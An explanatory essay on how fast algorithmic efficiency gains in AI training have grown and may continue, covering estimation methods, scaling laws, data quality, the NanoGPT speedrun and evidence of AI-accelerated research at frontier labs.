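# How fast will algorithmic efficiency gains in AI training continue?

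## What algorithmic efficiency gains are and how fast they have been

Algorithmic efficiency gains in AI training are reductions in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. They come from better model designs, training procedures and data. Developers can use these gains to reduce computation or to train a more capable model with the same amount. Over the past decade, the gains have been a major source of progress in language models, second to growth in computing power. Most published estimates of the gains are several-fold a year, but the uncertainty intervals are very wide, so any forecast of how long the gains will last starts from an uncertain rate.

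### Terms and a worked example

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. For language models, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

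Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything that comes later, including reinforcement learning, and it makes the pretrained model reason, follow instructions and do tasks. Pretraining loss is the average error of a pretrained model in predicting text it has not seen; lower is better. It falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a formula that researchers fit to this regularity is a scaling law. The best-known one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, has the form

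L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, E the error that no amount of scale removes, and A, B, α and β constants estimated from experiments.

A scaling law describes one set of techniques. Better techniques reach the same loss, or the same capability, with less compute, and the algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which they reduce it. If last year's methods needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a result that this year's methods reach with 10²⁴, the gain is 3x. Effective compute is the amount of training compute that a developer using the old methods would have needed for the same result. It equals actual training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. If efficiency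 improves 3x a year at the same time, effective compute grows 15x a year. Over two years it grows 225x, the product of a 25x increase in training compute and a 9x efficiency gain.

Differences in the yearly rate of efficiency gains compound. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 4 × 10²² in five years, compared with 10²⁰ if it improves 10x a year.

### The figures in the International AI Safety Report

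The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science written for policymakers by an international panel of experts, also gives the 3x figure used in this example. In Section 1.3, the panel listed the yearly growth of several inputs to cutting-edge models, including pretraining compute (4x), dataset size (2.5x) and algorithmic pretraining efficiency (3x), and marked only the efficiency figure as more uncertain. The 3x follows from evidence that the compute needed for a fixed level of language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. The panel projected three years of tripling, for a total improvement of about 27x by the end of 2026. Progress in image classification had been slower. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which is a halving every 16 months.

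The panel made few firm predictions about whether the gains would continue. It thought sudden, broad improvements in algorithms were rare but could not be ruled out, because there have been too few conceptual breakthroughs to extrapolate from. Even a real breakthrough might take years to produce gains, since engineers have to adapt it to existing hardware and some techniques deliver their full benefit only at large scale.

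The panel was more definite about consequences. Efficiency gains let developers build more capable models within a limited hardware budget, and actors with few resources can make cheap improvements in post-training. The price of generating a million words with a model as capable as GPT-3 also fell from about $25 in 2022 to almost $1 a year later, though hardware and profit margins contributed to that. The panel added that the exact rate of progress is important for policies that rely on monitoring training compute. A rule that applies above a fixed number of FLOP covers fewer models of any given capability each year, and its coverage shrinks faster when progress is faster.

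The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) put algorithmic efficiency gains at 1.5x to 3x a year. In the same series, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raised the estimate to 2x to 6x, alongside compute growth of 5x, and noted that experts disagree about how sustainable the gains are, especially after 2030. The 2026 edition also includes a projection that, at the upper bound of current estimates, equal capability could take 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That projection is too low for the report's own range, because 6x a year compounds to about 1,300x in four years, while a 100-fold saving over the same period needs only a little over 3x a year.

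### Fitting capability against compute and date

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually measure it as the growth in capability that training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that labour and capital don't explain. The contribution of any input missing from the compute figures is therefore counted as algorithmic efficiency.

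One way to estimate the residual is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and calendar date. The historical baseline comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), for which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They replaced the parameters and data in the scaling law above with "effective" parameters and data that grow exponentially with the date. A later model is therefore treated as if it were larger and had seen more text than it really had. The fit gives a growth rate for each effective quantity, and because compute is proportional to parameters times data, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

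Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation on held-out data and chose one in which the compute needed for fixed performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7x a year, which researchers round to 3x, with an interval of about 1.8x to 6.3x. Pooling the ten best versions changed the central estimate only slightly, to 7.8 months, but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, so much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of equation. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the central rate implies a compute saving of about 22,000x, while physical compute grew roughly a million-fold. Ho and colleagues cautioned that they saw no saving of even 10,000x in their data.

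Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score. They then wrote capability as

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's score, F its training compute, k the return to an increase in the logarithm of compute, and b the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k they compared models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, where the recipe stays the same and only the scale changes, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by that much, log F can fall by 0.297/0.168 while C stays where it was, so the compute requirement shrinks by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

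Small changes in k change the estimate a lot, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The LLaMA 2 models, with k at 0.20, imply gains of 4x a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models, with k at 0.12, imply 20x. Across the three generations, the estimates range from 1x to 50x, and the data include only four models from each. The equation also assumes that k is constant, which rules out techniques whose benefit grows with scale.

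Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied similar reasoning to a measure closer to practical work. The evaluation group METR defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of software task, measured by how long human professionals take, that the agent completes with 50% reliability. In round numbers, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3x a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a 1% increase in compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%, so lengthening it 3.3x takes nearly 14 times as much effective compute. If training compute grows about 4x a year, algorithms and data account for the remaining 3.5x or so. The paper's own fit also gives about 3.5x, with a 95% interval of roughly 2x to 37x; Anson Ho, lead author of the two earlier studies, later rounded it to 3x. Unlike the 2024 baseline, this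 estimate includes some gains from post-training, but it depends on the 0.45% figure, which comes from just two model families.

### Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed level

The alternative method leaves out most of the equation. A researcher picks a capability level and tracks how the least training compute used to reach it changes over time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for lucky guesses. A major developer's model first reached that score in January 2023. In data through March 2025, the compute requirement fell 50-fold among major developers, or at least 6x a year. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

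So the estimate depends heavily on whose models are in the sample and on the performance level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image classification, found that estimates of this kind varied about tenfold between easy and hard thresholds. When there are few models at each level, one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with around a fifth of the training compute, which would imply an annual gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. Medians are steadier, and the median in Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* is 16x.

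Ho weighed these results in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The guess covers all training, including post-training, so it is consistent with a figure of 3x for pretraining alone. Ho described it as a personal judgement that could change from day to day.

Efficiency gains can also be checked without a large dataset, by comparing two models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, with about the same compute as GPT-3 from 2020, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Ho used OpenAI's other non-reasoning models to estimate how much extra pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement, and calculated a gain of 2x to 5x a year. Part of the gain comes from using fewer parameters per token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, the model has 20.9 billion parameters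 but activates only 3.6 billion for each token, while GPT-3 used all 175 billion, so the same compute covers almost fifty times as many tokens. Even this simple comparison gives a wide range, since 2x a year compounds to 32x over five years and 5x a year to about 3,000x.

### Why the intervals are so wide

Every model in such a dataset needs a release date, a capability score and a figure for training compute. Leading developers often don't disclose training compute. Benchmarks saturate within a few years or even months, after which all good models get similar scores, and few tests can compare models released a decade apart. Developers have also tended to scale up and improve their methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change raised the score. Some also tune their models to the tests, which inflates measured progress, and Ho was slightly more sceptical of fast rates for this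 reason.

Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. Developers now work hard on training models to reason, and early reasoning models gained the equivalent of roughly 10x more compute on some science and mathematics tests. But developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend. The main published rate that Ho could find was an informal estimate of 3x a year in Anthropic's safety policy, which gave no reasoning for it.

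*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises an objection that better data would not remove. The equation in the 2024 baseline makes algorithmic quality depend only on the date, as though every laboratory had equally good methods in any given year. But laboratories differ, and they choose how much compute and data to use knowing how good their own methods are. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes to data some improvements that came from methods, and its estimate of progress over time is too low. If laboratories with better methods instead use less data, because they can lead the market without an enormous dataset, the fit underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much improvement to the passage of time, so its estimate of progress is too high.

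Whitfill could not establish which of these holds, but found one clue suggesting that progress has been overestimated. The exponent on data in the scaling law, β, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm constant, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Estimating progress involves dividing by β, so a rough correction would cut the growth rate by a factor of about nine. If applied to the whole rate, that would reduce 3x a year to about 1.1x. Whitfill advised against taking the factor literally, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. In simulations with true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when hidden quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

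The premise of the objection is sound. In a sample of 809 models, Mertens and colleagues found that some developers get up to 61 times more out of their compute than others, and that a single developer's models differ by a factor of 41 between the 90th and the 10th percentile. But their regression partly answers the objection. It includes a separate level of quality for each major developer and still shows field-wide progress of 7.5x between 2022–23 and 2024–25, or about 3.5x a year measured between the midpoints of the two periods. The two 2025 estimates of 6x and 3.5x are also somewhat protected from the objection, because they estimate the return to compute within single model families. A correction as large as ninefold therefore looks unlikely, though only experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, as Whitfill proposed, could exclude it.

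### The case for extrapolating

Measurements of quite different things have found efficiency gains of several-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds evidence from the cost of running models to estimates based on text prediction, benchmark scores and the length of software tasks. The price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has fallen by about 3x a year for open-weight models after allowing for cheaper hardware, which is close to the rate for pretraining. For image classification, the compute requirement halved every nine months, or fell 2.5x a year. These results are not fully independent, because several of the language-model estimates rely on Epoch AI's figures for training compute and all of them infer efficiency from historical data. Still, the true rate could be close to zero only if they were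 all much too high.

The trend has also continued as the techniques behind it have changed. The 2024 baseline covers a period in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced recurrent neural networks. Ho and colleagues estimated that this change was equivalent to about 7x more compute, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, so most of the decade's gains came from other improvements. When they split their data at each year from 2016 to 2020, progress was never slower after the split and was usually a little faster, though the test was too weak to detect small changes. Reasoning models, the next large shift, arrived in September 2024, and Epoch AI has since measured growth of 14 ECI points a year at the frontier, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Compute also contributed to this growth in capability, but there is no sign here that algorithmic gains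 are running out.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) found no clear evidence that efficiency gains would depart from their historical rate, a doubling of effective compute every eight months, provided that compute and data keep growing as they have. Frontier training compute grew steeply throughout the period these estimates cover, so they don't show how fast efficiency would improve without that growth.

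## The case that gains will slow when compute and data stop growing

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess was that training becomes 10x more efficient each year. That implies a gain of about a million times between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. The two designs differ far less than that. DeepSeek-V3 has newer variants of attention and positional encoding, the parts of a transformer that relate words to each other and track their order, and it is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. Ho gave two explanations and thought both played a part. A few techniques may save more compute the larger the training run, so that growth in compute gets measured as better algorithms. Training data has also improved a great deal. On either explanation, part of the measured gain depends on growth in compute or in the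 supply of good data, and it should shrink if that growth slows.

### Techniques that save more at larger scale

A scale-dependent innovation is a technique whose efficiency gain grows with training compute. The main experimental evidence for such innovations comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) with up to 29 million parameters, using roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per run. According to their fits, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

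The advantage grows because the transformer's curve is steeper. Leaving aside the error that no amount of scale removes, the transformer's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.093, where C is training compute, and the LSTM's in proportion to C^−0.067. To keep up, the LSTM's compute has to grow as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio between the two therefore follows

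gain ∝ C^0.39

so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. From 3 × 10¹⁶ to 10²³ FLOP is about six and a half tenfold steps. They multiply the gain by roughly 300, which takes it from 29x to around 9,000x, and nobody has to invent anything along the way.

Gundlach and colleagues combined this extrapolation with estimates for other techniques. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023, they got a total gain since 2012 of 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. Two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers (352x) and a better balance between model size and data (3.7x). Following an influential scaling law from 2020 meant spending most additional compute on larger models. With their 2022 law, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that data should grow as fast as parameters. At large scales, the efficiency lost to a poor balance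 grows with compute.

The remaining gains come to 2.6x, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* converts to about 9% a year. Gundlach and colleagues had tested many of these smaller changes by swapping activation functions, normalization methods, optimizers and other components one at a time, and most gave efficiency gains of less than 2x. Removing four of the main post-2017 refinements together left the slope of the transformer's curve almost unchanged.

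The large totals are much less certain than the small-scale measurements. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485x or 35,860x, even with the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. Ho added that the strength of scale dependence could change with scale. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but they don't establish how large it has become.

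Extrapolating a measured rate of progress is risky because the rate depends on the baseline. If a series of mixture-of-experts transformers uses the same methods with ever more compute, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x, which is a rate of progress of zero. A trend measured against the methods of 2012 can therefore keep rising for years after developers have stopped finding better ones.

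### Gains from better data

Patel and Han (2026) measured the contribution of data separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose an open model recipe and a public text collection to represent that year's practice, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to recent ones such as UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text that improves models. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because loss on any single collection would favour models trained on similar text.

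At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute requirement 12.0x and better models reduced it 3.7x. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it about 44x, or 1.9x a year. Better data alone reduced it 1.5x a year.

Data may account for a smaller share of the gains at the frontier. Patel and Han pointed out that carefully chosen text helps a small model because it has little capacity, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large compute budget would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger, less selective collection. They added that model improvements may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing instability and memory shortages. A comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure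 that benefit.

Other evidence supports this. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web collections were within 3x of one another in efficiency, though the researchers who ran it claimed 10x for their own new collection. In a separate essay, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach looked at recent replications of GPT-2 trained on better text. The smallest version matched the original's score on one benchmark with roughly a tenth of the tokens, but the largest needed about a third. Part of even that saving came from more efficient use of data rather than higher quality, because OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times. Gundlach estimated that quality alone, with the size of the collection fixed, gave a 2x to 4x gain over the period.

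### What a slowdown would do

If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute as C^0.39, it increases about 1.9x a year while compute grows 5x a year. If compute grows only 2.5x a year, the advantage increases 1.4x, and if compute is constant, it stops increasing. Forecasters often multiply growth in compute by a fixed rate of efficiency gains, as in the 15x example earlier. This overstates future progress if efficiency gains slow when compute growth does.

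Compute limits would also make new techniques harder to find. A technique whose benefit depends on scale can help only a little in a small experiment, or even hurt performance, so researchers who can't run large tests may discard it. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that energy shortages, chip supply or regulation could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Automated AI researchers would face the same limits if they had no additional compute.

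So far, the compute used to train frontier models has kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 4x to 6x a year since 2020 (90% interval), and the largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But chip supply is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI also saw signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

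Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while if developers use more of their chips for each run or train for longer. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimated that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). The leading companies are also still taking a larger share of the chip supply, with Anthropic's spending on compute growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Training compute could therefore keep growing 5x a year for some time, but not indefinitely while chip sales grow half as fast.

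A slowdown would matter most at the frontier. In data from Mertens and colleagues, frontier training compute grew about 5,000-fold, far more than the 7.5x gain from shared methods. They were unsure whether compute could keep growing at its historical rate, and warned that frontier progress might slow significantly if it didn't.

Data could become a constraint even if compute doesn't. Developers can only improve a fixed body of text so much by filtering it, and people aren't producing another internet's worth of text. Patel and Han expect pretraining gains to stall if they come mainly from better data and the supply of data runs short, though they had no positive reason to think this was happening.

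### A test at fixed scale

The argument depends on researchers continuing to look for techniques that need scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests they may have favoured these techniques because compute was growing. With a fixed compute budget, they might learn to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a small-scale test of whether gains slow when compute and data stop growing. Entrants compete to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on a web-text collection called FineWeb in the shortest time. They all use eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same data, but can change the model's design and the training method.

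The starting code took 45 minutes in May 2024. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set through March 2026 and found that the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. Much of that came from catching up with existing work. Techniques that entrants imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed 6.7x, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6x. Because the starting point resembled the methods of 2019, Gundlach spread the improvement over seven years and got about 1.6x a year. Almost all of it came from using fewer operations, and only about 1.1x from running them faster.

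Progress continued after the easy imports ran out. The record reached 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. From January 2025 to March 2026, the record improved by just under 2x a year overall. METR (2026) also estimated, from interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's reading of the code, that each 1% improvement took around 16 hours of work, with no clear rise as the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and doubted that the hours needed would stay flat over a wider range.

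These gains don't appear to depend on scale, at least within the range tested. Gundlach found them similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and slightly larger in the smaller model. Muon, an optimizer from the contest, has since been used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Some other techniques probably won't transfer, since some entries exploit quirks of this particular model and target, and the contest's founder has said some techniques are unlikely to scale.

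The speedrun also suggests that the earlier experiments missed some gains. The results of Gundlach and colleagues imply a 2.85x gain at this scale from 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.77x. Gundlach attributed part of the gap to tricks that work only in the speedrun, but thought the experiments had likely left out some real innovations. So the 9% a year left over for scale-independent techniques is probably too low. If compute stopped growing, the speedrun suggests that pretraining could still become 1.6x to 2x more efficient each year for a time, compared with the usual estimate of 3x.

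The cost of reproducing the largest GPT-2, where better data is also allowed, gives a similar figure. Andrej Karpathy, whose code the speedrun started from, reported in a January 2026 post, reproduced by Willison (2026), that this cost had fallen from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years. That is 600x, or about 2.5x a year. Gundlach estimated that computing became roughly ten times cheaper between 2019 and 2024. Dividing out that tenfold drop leaves 60x, or 1.8x a year.

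### Progress without larger training runs

Recent frontier models are harder to explain by scale dependence. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI attributed this to OpenAI's focus on post-training. More generally, Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data explained this more easily than techniques that need scale.

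Growth in other kinds of compute may have partly compensated for the smaller final training run. Epoch AI noted that the faster progress since reasoning models arrived coincided with heavier reinforcement learning and more compute for answering. An index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to need a larger training run than GPT-4.5. The episode shows that capability can rise while the final training run shrinks, but not that progress would continue if all compute stopped growing.

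Benchmark results also differ by subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score a model can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. On four of six benchmarks, the limits estimated from earlier models still closely matched later ones, so newer methods had added little at a given amount of compute. The limit kept rising in mathematical reasoning. Gundlach, too, found it more plausible that data drives progress on specialized tests, such as advanced mathematics, than on general text prediction.

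Developers can also make new data most deliberately for specialized skills. They now train on large amounts of synthetic text generated by other models, and Ho cited the Phi series of small models as evidence that such text can greatly reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Patel and Han did not test whether adding synthetic text to a training collection makes the resulting model worse. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning. A shortage of web text therefore need not end the gains from data, though further improvements may cost more than filtering the web did.

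## The case that AI-driven research will keep gains going or speed them up

Efficiency gains also depend on research effort, and AI systems now supply a growing share of it. If they supply enough, the gains could continue or even accelerate while compute grows slowly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought pretraining could conceivably see a rush of fundamental advances as soon as 2027, like the one AI had recently started in mathematics. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded that AI already makes researchers at Anthropic many times faster. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

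Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, barring a deliberate slowdown, some company will have AI researchers in 2027 that it would choose over the best human team in the world working without AI. The evidence that influenced them most was METR's investigation inside Anthropic, which is also the basis of Cotra's argument.

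### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Its staff, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

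The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, which METR said could be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

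Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that a single jump at Claude Mythos, a larger model line, could explain the results from released models with no other change of pace. The unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. If that is right, part of the doubling is a one-off gain and the lasting acceleration is smaller.

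METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, though it thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Some public data supports the speed-up itself, but the estimate of AI's contribution rests largely on METR's judgement.

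### From doubled progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra's argument for this starts from effective compute, the product of training compute and the accumulated efficiency gain. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates of the two add:

g_E = g_C + g_A

Here g_E is the growth rate of effective compute, g_C that of training compute and g_A that of efficiency. If g_E doubles while g_C stays the same, efficiency has to provide all the additional growth, and g_A rises by a factor of

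2 + g_C/g_A

Cotra estimated this factor at roughly 2.5 to 3, which is consistent with training compute having grown between half as fast and just as fast as efficiency. If compute grows 5x a year, the factor is 2.7 using Ho's best guess that efficiency grows 10x a year, and 3.5 using the older figure of 3x.

These factors apply to the logarithm of yearly growth, so a doubling turns 15x growth in effective compute into 225x. If training compute still provided 5x of that, efficiency would have to improve 45x a year instead of 3x. If efficiency had previously improved 10x a year, it would now have to improve 500x. These rates are a reason to doubt the conversion from index points to effective compute, which assumes that a tenfold increase in compute is worth as many points as before. If newer training methods get more points from the same increase, the required efficiency gain is smaller.

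The next step is from efficiency to labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute are about equally important:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times for the increase in the rate of discovery, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. With no extra experiment compute, that increase takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. This result depends heavily on the assumed weights. It would take 2.8 to 5.2 times as much labour if labour counted for two thirds, and 8 to 27 times as much if it counted for one third.

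The requirement also rises over time, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and Anthropic's human workforce grows no faster than it used to. Cotra therefore guessed that AI now has to make researchers about 10x faster. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speedup of about 12x. The agreement between the two figures is only weak support, because Cotra thought the true figure could be substantially higher or lower, and Lifland and colleagues warned that self-reports may be too optimistic.

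Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7x faster. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

### A late effect of reinforcement learning?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation of the Anthropic data in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in late 2026. nostalgebraist suggested that large-scale reinforcement learning sped up Anthropic's progress as it had OpenAI's, but later. The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled its pace in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's pace did not increase similarly until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled and then held steady. These were single doublings at each company,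 and the frontier as a whole has not doubled its pace twice.

This fits METR's view that factors other than AI helped to start the acceleration. However, METR's 80% refers to the current acceleration, and its reasons for that figure are redacted. The explanation also affects the forecast. If reinforcement learning explains the acceleration, it would still count as an efficiency gain but would raise the pace only once, whereas AI-driven research should keep raising the pace as the models improve. A single year of noisy scores is too little data to tell a one-time increase in pace from a continuing one.

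### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and so doesn't affect pretraining loss. If that loss has also started to fall faster, reinforcement learning can't explain that part of the acceleration.

Pretraining loss at OpenAI has begun to fall faster. In November 2026 the company published the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses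 and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The first line doesn't show how uneven progress was. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at the fitted rate. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

A plot of loss against date can't show how much of the recent fall came from efficiency. Loss would be the same whether compute grew tenfold and efficiency threefold or compute grew threefold and efficiency tenfold, because effective compute grows thirtyfold either way. If the reducible loss, L − E, falls as a power γ of effective compute, it shrinks at the rate γ(g_C + g_A), where g_C and g_A are the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency, so the plot gives information only about their sum.

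Even the sum cannot be calculated without E and γ for this sample of code. If γ is 0.093, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would correspond to about 7x more effective compute with E at zero, but about 1,200x with E at 0.6.

The timing may also have a mundane explanation that doesn't require AI researchers. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before. Once it had fixed the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and catch up on scale in a few quick steps. gw didn't claim to know that this had happened, but considered it the default explanation. If it is correct, some of the steep fall in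 2026 would reflect research progress made in 2024 and 2025.

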